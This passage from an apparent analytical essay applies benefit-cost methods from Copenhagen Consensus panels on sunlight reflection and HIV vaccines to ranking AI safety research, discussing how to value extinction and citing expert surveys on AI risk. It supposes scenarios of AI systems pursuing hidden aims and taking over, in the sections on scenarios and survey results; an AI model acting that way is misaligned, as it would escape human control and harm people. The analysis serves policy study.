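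Bickel and Lane declined to do such an analysis because the uncertainties were so deep that it would do "little more than formalize our perplexity". The probabilities would have been guesses, but Bickel and Lane were also guessing when they assumed that the research would certainly produce a usable technology. Even the rough version of the analysis shows that the answer depends heavily on what governments would do without the research, which readers can't see from a single ratio of 1,000.

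They invited readers who doubted success to multiply the ratio by their own estimate of its probability, and noted that even a 10% chance would leave the ratio at 100. Experts may not agree even roughly on that probability. Bickel and Lane cite a study that asked three experts how likely research on new inorganic solar cells was to succeed. One put the chance at 0.001 and another at 0.64. Multiplying a ratio of 1,000 by those probabilities would give 1 and 640.

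### Why the panel ranked it twelfth

The 2012 panel ranked this research 12th, ten places below a malaria treatment subsidy with a benefit-cost ratio of 35, although sorting by ratio alone would have put it near the top. A panelist who accepted the rest of the calculation would have needed to put the chance of success below 3.5% to justify that order on those grounds alone. Panelists may also have marked the estimate down because it was so extreme.

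The panel explained briefly that the research was worth some money, at low cost, to explore the technology's costs, benefits and risks. The members' individual rankings, which Lomborg prints, varied widely. Finn Kydland put the research first, Nancy Stokey third, Vernon Smith 12th, Robert Mundell 13th and Thomas Schelling 15th, so the median was 12th. Schelling still saw a reason to do it, writing that if the idea was a bad one, the sooner people found out the better.

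Stokey regretted not putting it first, but she didn't rely on the ratio of 1,000. She thought of the technology as insurance against a climate emergency and said nobody could assess its expected benefits with any accuracy. The chance of needing it in the next century might be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and the benefit if it were needed might be $0.1 trillion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Multiplying the lowest figures gives an expected benefit of $10 million, and multiplying the highest gives $100 billion. If the research cost $500 million, the benefit-cost ratio could be anywhere from 0.02 to 200.

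Bickel and Lane had asked for $600 million over four years for the research. The panel budgeted $1 billion a year for it but was less generous in its ranking.

Research on raising crop yields ranked higher, at sixth. Stokey explained that its long track record made its payoff fairly predictable. She wrote that the panel had little evidence on what more funding would achieve for most of the other research proposals. For example, she asked whether many ideas for an HIV vaccine lacked funding.

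### An HIV vaccine a little sooner

A year earlier, another panel had considered how to spend an extra $10 billion over five years on HIV/AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. For the assessment paper on vaccines, *Vaccine Research and Development*, Hecht, Jamison and colleagues (2011) spoke to three scientists, all working on an HIV vaccine, about its prospects. Based on these conversations, they assumed that a vaccine would prevent half of infections and would be ready by 2030 if the world kept spending about $900 million a year on research.

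They first asked whether it was worth continuing at that rate. They assumed that 80% of people aged 10 to 49 in sub-Saharan Africa would get the vaccine, at $60 or $150 for a full course. Each infection prevented would save medical costs and 29 years of life for someone who would have gone untreated, or 15 years for someone who would have been treated. The benefits were between 2 and 67 times the combined cost of research and vaccination.

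That figure is of little use to a funder who controls only a small part of the research budget, because most of the spending will happen anyway. Hecht and colleagues therefore also calculated, in four steps, what another $100 million a year would achieve.

1. An extra $100 million a year is an 11% increase in spending. The authors assumed that each 1% increase would shorten the wait for a vaccine by either 0.5% or 0.2%. Over 19 years, that brings the vaccine forward by 1.05 or 0.42 years.
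2. The extra spending raises the total cost of the research, discounted at 3%, from $13.9 billion to $15.4 billion.
3. If the vaccine arrives 1.05 years early, the research also ends early, which reduces the total to $14.6 billion. The net extra cost is $0.7 billion.
4. Having the vaccine 1.05 years sooner is worth $73.5 billion, if a year of life is worth $5,000 and the discount rate is 4%. Dividing by $0.7 billion gives a ratio of about 105.

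The paper repeats this calculation with other values. The headings in its results table seem to be swapped, because the table shows higher ratios for the smaller gain in time, which contradicts the paper's text and arithmetic. With the headings corrected, the ratios are as follows.

| Value of a year of life | Discount rate | Vaccine 0.42 years sooner | Vaccine 1.05 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
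| $1,000 | 3% | 6 | 26 |
| $1,000 | 5% | 4 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 3% | 22 | 106 |
| $5,000 | 5% | 16 | 71 |

The larger gain in time is two and a half times the smaller one, but its benefit-cost ratios are more than four times as high because finishing sooner also saves more money on research.

The first step is the weakest. The scientists said that five to ten large grants to selected research groups would speed up progress substantially, but the 0.5% and 0.2% were assumptions, and the paper calls the exercise hypothetical. Experts also thought more money was unlikely to speed any single vaccine through its trials, so it would have to work by adding candidates, which is what Stokey asked about.

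The paper also assumes that a vaccine will certainly arrive. It includes a 10% chance of a cure that would make the vaccine nearly worthless, but no chance that the vaccine research fails. If the research instead has a 50% chance of success and otherwise runs for all 19 years without producing anything, the expected benefit of the extra money falls by half, to about $37 billion. Its expected cost rises to $1.1 billion, because failed research doesn't end early. The benefit-cost ratio falls from 105 to 33.

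Bickel and Lane defend their assumption of success by pointing out that the main 2009 proposal for energy research made it too. Assuming success would not change the ranking of research proposals if they all had the same chance of succeeding, because that chance would multiply every benefit equally. But it makes every such proposal look too good when compared with malaria treatment, which already works.

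Salomon's perspective paper, *Vaccine Research and Development* (2011), was favorable overall but raised a problem with valuing any future technology. A funder who pays for research today has to guess how people will use the result years later, and whether something better will be available by then. The guess matters a great deal because vaccinating people against HIV would cost far more than developing the vaccine. At a discount rate of 3%, Hecht and colleagues put the research at $13.9 billion and the vaccinations at $39 billion or $98 billion. That money would have to come from the same budgets as other HIV programs.

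Salomon varied the assumptions one at a time from a central case with a benefit-cost ratio of 18.5. The value of a year of life had the most influence. The share of people vaccinated could matter more than any of the others, and under one plausible pattern of costs, vaccinating 40% of people instead of 80% cut the ratio by about half. He also compared a vaccine with a drug that cures HIV. A reasonably priced cure would probably be better, but comparing research on the two would require estimates of each one's chance of success, which nobody had made.

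The panel still ranked vaccine research first among its five priorities, according to aidsmap's *Expert panel picks 'best buys' for HIV prevention*. In 2012, when a panel compared the same $100 million a year for vaccine research with projects of every kind, it ranked 14th. Schelling and Vernon Smith sat on both panels, and in 2012 Schelling ranked it fourth and Smith 22nd.

### What has happened since

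The scientists whom Hecht and colleagues interviewed expected an HIV vaccine to prove at least moderately effective in trials by 2020 to 2025, but none has. *vaccine challenges ahead*, from the HIV prevention group AVAC, reported in 2022 that major trials had brought disappointing results. In October 2025, Treatment Action Group's *TAG HIV Research Network Statements* still described an effective vaccine as one of the most significant challenges scientists face. The virus mutates far faster than influenza and infects the cells that coordinate the immune response.

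A vaccine may still come, so the delay doesn't prove that the research was a bad bet, but it does show that the date of 2030 was too uncertain to rely on heavily. IAVI's *HIV prevention at a crossroads* (2025) argues for continued vaccine research but acknowledges that other kinds of prevention have also improved. Those improvements leave fewer infections for a vaccine to prevent, the kind of change Salomon had warned about.

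HIV research did help against Covid. Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine used a modified cold virus, Ad26, to carry genetic instructions into cells. The company was already testing the same carrier in an HIV vaccine, which later failed. In 2020 the US government also built its network for large Covid vaccine trials mainly from existing HIV research networks, which had trained staff and clinics in many countries.

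Hecht and colleagues had said such side benefits were probably substantial but left them out of the ratio. Including them would be hard even now. Most other Covid vaccines did not use Ad26, and the government could have built a trial network from scratch, so only the time saved and the extra doses made possible count as benefits of the HIV research. In 2011 nobody could have predicted which disease it would help fight. A panel could add the same percentage to every research proposal for unplanned benefits, but this would not change their order. To change the order, it would need a reason to expect more unplanned benefits from one field than from another, such as tools with many other uses.

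Research on reflecting sunlight has moved slowly despite promising benefit-cost ratios. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon in the stratosphere, but they met public opposition and abandoned the project in 2024 without releasing anything. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. In their first calculation, Bickel and Lane assumed that use of the technology would start in 2025, but no government had begun using it by then. They also assumed that the research needed only money, when it needed the public's permission too.

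### Using the two templates for AI safety

The calculation for sunlight reflection can serve as an *option template*. It needs a defined technology, the probability *p* that research will make it work, the probability *a* that people will then use it, the average net benefit *V* compared with what they would otherwise have done, and the cost of the research *C*:

BCR = *p* × *a* × *V* ÷ *C*

The HIV calculation can serve as a *time-gained template*. It needs a discovery that is coming anyway, the number of years *s* by which extra money would bring it forward, the benefit *B* of having it one year sooner, and the net extra cost *C*:

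BCR = *s* × *B* ÷ *C*

The option template fits research on securing model weights fairly well. The product is a better-defended data center, and the developer decides whether to install the defenses. Interpretability is harder to fit because it has no agreed finished product. An author would have to invent one, and that choice could determine the benefit-cost ratio.

Suppose that hidden faults in AI models will cause $20 billion in expected harm, and that two authors evaluate the same $100 million research program. The first defines the product as a reliable test for hidden aims. She estimates a 20% chance that it will work and a 50% chance that developers will use it and hold back models that fail. If both happen, she expects it to prevent 80% of the harm. The expected benefit is $1.6 billion, for a ratio of 16. The second author defines the product as a tool that helps engineers find some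 faults. He estimates an 80% chance that it will work and the same 50% chance of use, but expects it to prevent only 5% of the harm, so his ratio is 4.

The decision to use the product is also less clear-cut than in the earlier cases. Governments would decide whether to reflect sunlight, and health ministries would decide whether to buy a vaccine. Each AI developer would decide separately whether to use an interpretability method, and would decide again for each new model, often while a competitor was close to catching up. The results might be ambiguous too. An author could replace *a* with an average over all these decisions, but would have almost no data to estimate it with.

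The time-gained template avoids some of this, since an author can assume steady progress without describing the result in detail. But the author must still assume that the discovery will come eventually, which is far from certain for alignment theory, and that each year gained is worth about the same. The second assumption was reasonable for HIV, because a vaccine that arrives a year sooner prevents roughly a year's worth of infections whenever it arrives. But a method for controlling very capable AI systems has to be ready before those systems are. A year gained prevents nothing if the method would have been ready in time anyway, or if it will be too late even with the extra money.

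For research with a deadline, the expected benefit of finishing a year earlier is the harm the method would prevent multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls within the year gained. Suppose a $100 million grant would bring a method forward from 2040 to 2039, and the method would prevent $100 billion in harm if it came in time. If there is a 5% chance that the first system to need it will appear in that year, the expected benefit is $5 billion and the benefit-cost ratio is 50. If the chance is 0.1%, perhaps because such systems will almost certainly appear much earlier, the same research has a ratio of 1.

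An author would also need to change the assumption about how research responds to money. Hecht and colleagues applied theirs to an 11% increase in spending. If each 1% increase always cut the original wait by 0.5%, tripling the budget would make an HIV vaccine appear immediately. The error hardly matters at 11%, but a field that now receives $20 million a year would grow sixfold if it got another $100 million. The author would need to assume that each further increase saves less time. If the wait is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, for instance, tripling the budget shortens it from 19 years to about 11.

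A funder can sometimes pay for a first phase of research without having to value the whole program. Bickel and Lane observed that the first phase of research on sunlight reflection, mostly laboratory work and computer modeling, made up about 12% of the ten-year cost, and that people would probably learn a lot from it. Starting with a small first phase might also suit alignment theory. Suppose a $50 million program has a 5% chance of producing $2 billion in benefits. Its expected benefit is $100 million, for a benefit-cost ratio of 2. If the first $5 million would show for certain whether the program can succeed, the funder would spend the other $45 million only 5% of the time. The expected cost would then be $7.25 million and the ratio nearly 14.

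This works only if a cheap first phase is informative. Robock doubted that small releases of particles could show what large ones would do to the climate. Similarly, an AI safety method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can be sure until those models exist.

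## What preventing a catastrophe is worth

Both the option template and the time-gained template require a dollar value for the harm that the research would prevent. For a harm as large as human extinction, that value depends on the dollar value of a life, whose lives are counted, and the discount rate. Reasonable choices can change the total by a factor of thousands, but some of these differences don't affect how the agendas rank.

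### From small risks to mass death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from how much money people trade for small changes in their risk of death. They ask people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year, often by one in 10,000. They also look at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

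One can price a catastrophe by multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people who would die. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. A $100 million grant would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in 100 million, even counting only American lives.

*Global Warming* (2008), the climate paper for that year's panel, valued preventing a malaria death in sub-Saharan Africa at $100,000, or 200 times the average income there. The disease paper for the same panel valued it at $15,000, so preventing the same death counted almost seven times as much if a climate project did it.

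The value of a statistical life (VSL) is harder to apply to large risks. At a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death and $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. The second sum is more than a year's output per person in the United States, so people would probably not pay in proportion to the risk. This is not a problem for a $100 million grant, which changes each person's risk only slightly. But the VSL also reflects what people pay to avoid dying while their children and their country live on, and they might pay more to prevent a disaster that nobody survives.

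### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a society should give up to lower the risk that AI causes human extinction. It should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it brings in safety. If *s* is the share of income spent, this condition becomes:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = responsiveness of risk to spending × risk × value of life

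Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. Since the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years. Multiplying responsiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income. In January 2025 Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

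Jones's full model describes how the risk falls as spending grows. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share is far above 1.8% mainly because responsiveness at that level of spending is 0.275, many times his rough figure of 0.01. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers the optimal share to 8.3%. More effective spending can also lower it, to 12.5% in one case, because less money then removes most of the removable risk.

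Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33.1% of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, mostly when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the baseline inputs, the best share falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending is five times less effective.

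Jones has since published the paper as a book chapter, and the chapter's abstract repeats the main claims. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports the same average of just over 8% and puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

But the model's percentages look much too high given Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline case, a person who consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, the person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to get these percentages by comparing one year's sacrifice with a reduction in risk that takes ten years of spending to buy.

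With all ten years of sacrifice included, the first dollar in the baseline case returns only about 42 cents, so it is best to spend nothing. The same would be true in most of the random runs. But if the initial risk is 5% instead of 1%, the best share is again about 8% of GDP. The rough formula needs the same correction. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption, so the best share falls from 1.8% to about 0.18%. That is still about $56 billion a year for the United States, but this figure assumes a responsiveness of 0.01, which nobody has measured.

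### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that governments should spend much more, even if future generations count for nothing. They estimate that the US government could fund a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety, for less than $400 billion. AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion of that. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

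Their calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill five in nine Americans, if everyone faces the same risk. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
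4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20.

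The argument also needs the risk to be substantial. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley calculate a 17% chance of a global catastrophe this century from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, or about 1.85% per decade. One objection is that these figures are largely judgment, and that the risk may not be spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley reply that the risk only has to exceed some low value. The four steps don't use the 1.85%, but it shows how much the package would have to achieve. It is easy to believe that the package could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, but harder to believe that it could reduce it by 0.5 points, which is more than a quarter.

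Ord himself raised several objections in comments on an online version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, including that the size of the reduction is educated guesswork and that officials usually frown on basing large spending decisions on such guesses. The authors replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but the cautious ratio is only 1.6, so the package costs more than it returns if the true reduction is below 0.062 points.

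He also objected to treating the package as a unit. If half the money has a ratio of 2.6 and the other half 0.6, the average is 1.6, but a government should fund only the first half. The authors accepted the point and replied that each measure would plausibly pass on its own under less cautious assumptions. The problem is acute for AI safety, which accounts for so little of the package's cost that almost nothing about its own ratio can be inferred from the overall one.

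Ord's remaining objection is that the same package would bring the United Kingdom only a twenty-fifth of the benefit it would bring the United States, because the United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people and, by his estimate, uses a VSL about a fifth as high. A ratio of 20 for the United States would be 0.8 for the United Kingdom. The paper suggests that countries could share the cost. A panel concerned with global welfare would avoid this problem, because it would count the lives saved in every country.

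### If future people count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Jones makes a modest allowance for this by adding one future generation as large as the present population and valuing each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the value of preventing extinction and raises his baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the ten years of sacrifice fully counted, it raises the best share from zero to about 2.7%.

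The panel has no obvious reason to count only one generation. Humanity could last for thousands of generations, and if each life counts equally, losing all those future lives would be far worse than the deaths of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government acting on this view would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. Ord replied that a person can care greatly about future generations and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of present ones. This dispute matters less for a panel with a fixed budget, because the budget already limits the sacrifice, though the panel still has to decide how to spend it.

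Counting future people can change that decision a great deal. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%, and the chance that AI does so at 10%. The threat from AI is twice as large as the threat from nuclear war if a panel counts only the deaths of billions of people now living and treats the two disasters as equally deadly, but 100 times as large if it counts only the loss of humanity's future. The 100-fold figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because a nuclear war could leave survivors more exposed to other dangers.

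Refuges are an even clearer case. A well-stocked shelter might save only a few thousand people in a catastrophe that killed billions, so it is a poor way to save people alive today. But if those people could rebuild civilization, the shelter would protect nearly everything that matters to a panel concerned about the distant future.

### How the discount rate decides the total

A panel that counts future people still has to decide how much weight to give them. The discount rate sets that weight, though this is easy to overlook. Suppose that each future year of human life is as good as the present one, and that humanity would continue forever if there were no catastrophe. The table shows how much that future is worth today, in present years, and how much of its value lies more than a century away.

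| Discount rate | Value of the whole future, in present years | Share of value more than 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 3% | 33 | 5% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.8% |

At a discount rate of 5%, a panel could include every future generation and those born after the next century would add very little to the total, but at a rate of zero the total has no limit.

The Copenhagen Consensus had this argument over climate change in 2004. The economist William Cline wrote its assessment paper, which examined an internationally coordinated carbon tax, the Kyoto Protocol and a stricter tax meant to limit the worst damage. *Copenhagen review* (Quiggin, 2005) explains that Cline counted costs and benefits over about 200 years without marking down later ones merely for being later. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Climate Change Assessment, Cline* acknowledges that the choice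 of discounting can "drive sharply contrasting results" over such long periods. The benefits of all three policies exceeded their costs under Cline's assumptions, but not at a discount rate of 3%.

Robert Mendelsohn, one of the paper's official critics, attacked this choice. According to Lomborg (2006), in *Climate Change*, Mendelsohn believed Cline set an "artificially low discount rate" because Cline had already decided that distant damage was important. Mendelsohn also thought it fairer for later generations to pay for the damage their own emissions would cause. Cline answered that the usual discount rate in economics has no special authority for a problem that lasts centuries.

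Their disagreement is about both ethics and growth. Economists discount future benefits for two reasons. The first is pure time preference, giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Cline rejected this reason almost entirely. The second is that people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, growth of 2% a year adds about two percentage points to the discount rate.

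The best evidence against him is how people behave. *Global Warming* cites a calculation that if a whole economy used a rate as low as his, people would save enough more to cut present consumption by about 13%. They plainly do not value the future that highly in their own decisions. But people's impatience about their own income is weak evidence about how much a stranger's life should count in 2200. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* concludes that over such long periods, neither pure time preference nor growth justifies the usual practice of discounting, and that a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind it.

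The growth argument is even weaker for extinction, because it applies to extra dollars and extinction takes lives. Richer people also pay more for safety. If the VSL grows as fast as income, the rising value of each life roughly cancels the part of the discount rate that comes from growth, at least where a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. That leaves pure time preference, on which Cline and Mendelsohn had no shared evidence. Mendelsohn's point about fairness would even favor AI safety spending, since the present generation is building the systems.

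A panel could avoid choosing a single discount rate by calculating every ratio at two rates, as authors have done for earlier panels. But if both rates are 3% or higher, anyone born more than a hundred years from now still gets little weight.

### When the value cancels out

Fortunately for the panel, it often does not need to settle any of this. Suppose two agendas both reduce the chance of extinction at the same date. If *H* is the value of preventing extinction, *r* is the amount by which an agenda lowers its probability and *C* is the agenda's cost, then:

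BCR = *r* × *H* ÷ *C*

Dividing one agenda's benefit-cost ratio by the other's cancels *H*. If the two agendas cost the same and one lowers the probability twice as much, its ratio is twice as high whether extinction would cost $3 quadrillion or a million times that. Two panelists who disagree completely about future generations can therefore agree on the order, and they would gain more from arguing about *r* than about *H*.

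The value placed on preventing a catastrophe matters when projects prevent different harms. The table compares four imaginary projects that cost $100 million each, in a world of 8 billion people. It gives their expected benefits in lives of people alive today. The last two columns show the results if a panel counts extinction as 3 or 100 times worse than the deaths alone, because of the future people who would never live.

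| Project | Present lives only | Extinction 3 times worse | Extinction 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research P: lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in a million | 16,000 | 48,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Research Q: lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million | 8,000 | 24,000 | 800,000 |
| Research R: lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million by 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
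| Malaria prevention: saves one life per $5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

P is always twice as good as Q. But malaria prevention ranks first if only present lives count, and third if extinction is even three times worse than the deaths alone. Research R ranks above Q in the first column and below it in the others.

All four projects save lives, so raising the VSL from $1 million to $10 million would multiply every benefit by ten without changing the ranking. The VSL would affect the ranking if the panel also considered projects that mainly raise incomes, such as free trade or mobile-phone coverage. It would also affect the ranking if it varied with income, as it did in the 2008 climate paper. A pandemic that mostly killed people in poor countries would then count for less than one that killed as many people in rich countries, and research to prevent it would rank lower.

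The discount rate cancels out of a comparison between agendas only if their benefits arrive at the same time. If one agenda prevents a catastrophe in 2030 and another prevents an equally bad one in 2060, the earlier benefit is worth 4.3 times as much at a 5% rate, but only 1.35 times as much at 1%. Weight security might protect models that exist now, whereas alignment theory might not produce benefits for decades, so a panel ranking those two could not ignore the rate.

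A permanent loss of political freedom is harder to price than any of these harms. If a small group used AI to seize power forever without killing anyone, the loss measured by VSL would be zero, so the panel would have to judge how much worse life would be. If it thought a year under such a regime was worth 80% of a free year, the loss would be 20% as bad as extinction, and research that lowered its chance by six in a million would beat equally costly research that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. At 90%, the order would reverse. Counting more future generations would not change the ranking, because both losses are permanent and would grow in the same proportion.

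## Which catastrophes, how likely and how soon

The ranking of research agendas depends on how a panel divides the total probability of an AI catastrophe among scenarios, each a particular way in which AI could cause one. The total alone, say 10%, would hardly help the panel rank agendas because it multiplies every agenda's benefit equally, as the value of a life does.

The division matters because the agendas address different scenarios. Interpretability would mainly help prevent a takeover, in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer stop them. Dangerous-capability evaluations mainly help prevent misuse, in which people use AI to do mass harm.

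Suppose either catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Suppose also that spending $100 million on interpretability would remove 0.2% of the takeover risk, and that spending the same amount on evaluations would remove 0.3% of the misuse risk. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for three ways of dividing the same 10% between the two risks.

| Agenda | Takeover 8%, misuse 2% | Takeover 5%, misuse 5% | Takeover 2%, misuse 8% |
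|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 16,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Evaluations | 6,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 |

Interpretability comes first only if takeover makes up more than 60% of the total risk. Two panelists who agree on the 10% and on what each agenda would achieve could still rank the two agendas in opposite orders if they disagree about that share.

The split of risk between takeover and misuse matters less if one is far worse than the other. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people and misuse would kill 100 million, interpretability would rank first unless takeover made up less than about 2% of the risk. So the panel needs to estimate both the probability and the harm of each scenario.

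### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries for separate probabilities. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

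The study divides AI risk into 24 kinds, including unfair discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

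Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in another area, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. The table gives the average answers for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and for AI pursuing its own goals.

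| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

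The intervals describe uncertainty about the average answer, and individual experts differed far more. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

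A panel could try to take its scenario weights from this table. If it treats AI pursuing its own goals as takeover, and weapons and cyberattacks as misuse, takeover gets about 45% of the combined weight. That would rank evaluations ahead of interpretability in the hypothetical example above.

But the example assumed that both catastrophes were equally bad, and the study's definition covers harms of very different sizes. At $10 million per life, 1 million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial loss that also counts as catastrophic. The definition puts a very expensive cyberattack at the same level as human extinction. A panel would have to ask again, with separate levels for a mass-casualty event, a loss of human control and extinction.

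The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system's own aims. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon therefore belongs in both of the top two categories, and adding their probabilities would count it twice. Competition between developers is mainly a cause of other catastrophes. The team did not ask how likely at least one of the 24 was to happen.

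The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though at least one tournament counted only events that kill around 800 million people or more.

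Different experts rated different risks. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that 125 experts claimed knowledge of AI pursuing its own goals, and 84 claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. People often specialize in a danger because it worries them. If one group is more prone to alarm than the other, that difference will bias the scenario weights and could change the order of the agendas. The order would stay the same if every expert exaggerated by the same factor.

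The panel would also have to decide which column of the table to accept. New safeguards would cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralization by only about two-fifths.

### What AI safety leaders expect and want to fund

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's future, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

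The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and a panel would need to separate them. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others would not call it disempowerment if AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped the future.

Respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the range was 2027 to 2045.

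They then rated whether people working on these threats should put more or less effort into each one, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest result was for takeover by a group of humans using AI, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims averaged −0.14, but views differed by timeline. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned strongly toward less. Perhaps the second group thought others would have time to deal with it.

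Respondents favored advocacy and policy when asked which fields most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. All four agendas in this ranking are technical, so a panel of these respondents might have objected to the list before ranking it.

One critic argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. Several of those essays urged more work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and said the survey mostly amplified existing voices. An organizer replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about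 the essays, but not to the one about the invitations, which the organizer partly accepted.

The critic also found the question about resources unclear. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have wanted to shift money between areas within a fixed total. A Copenhagen-style panel avoids this problem by fixing the budget.

The 25% is weak evidence about the true risk because of who was sampled. The link between timing and priorities is more informative, because even within this circle, where people share many assumptions, those who expected AGI at different dates wanted to fund different things.

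### Research that arrives too late

An agenda that needs ten years is worth little if the danger comes in three. Suppose a quick agenda takes one year and would remove 1% of the risk whenever the danger comes. A slow agenda costs the same, takes ten years and would remove *k*% of the risk, but only if the danger comes after that. If there is a probability *q* that the danger comes within three years, and it otherwise comes after more than ten, the slow agenda can expect to remove *k* × (1 − *q*) percent. It ranks first if:

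*k* > 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

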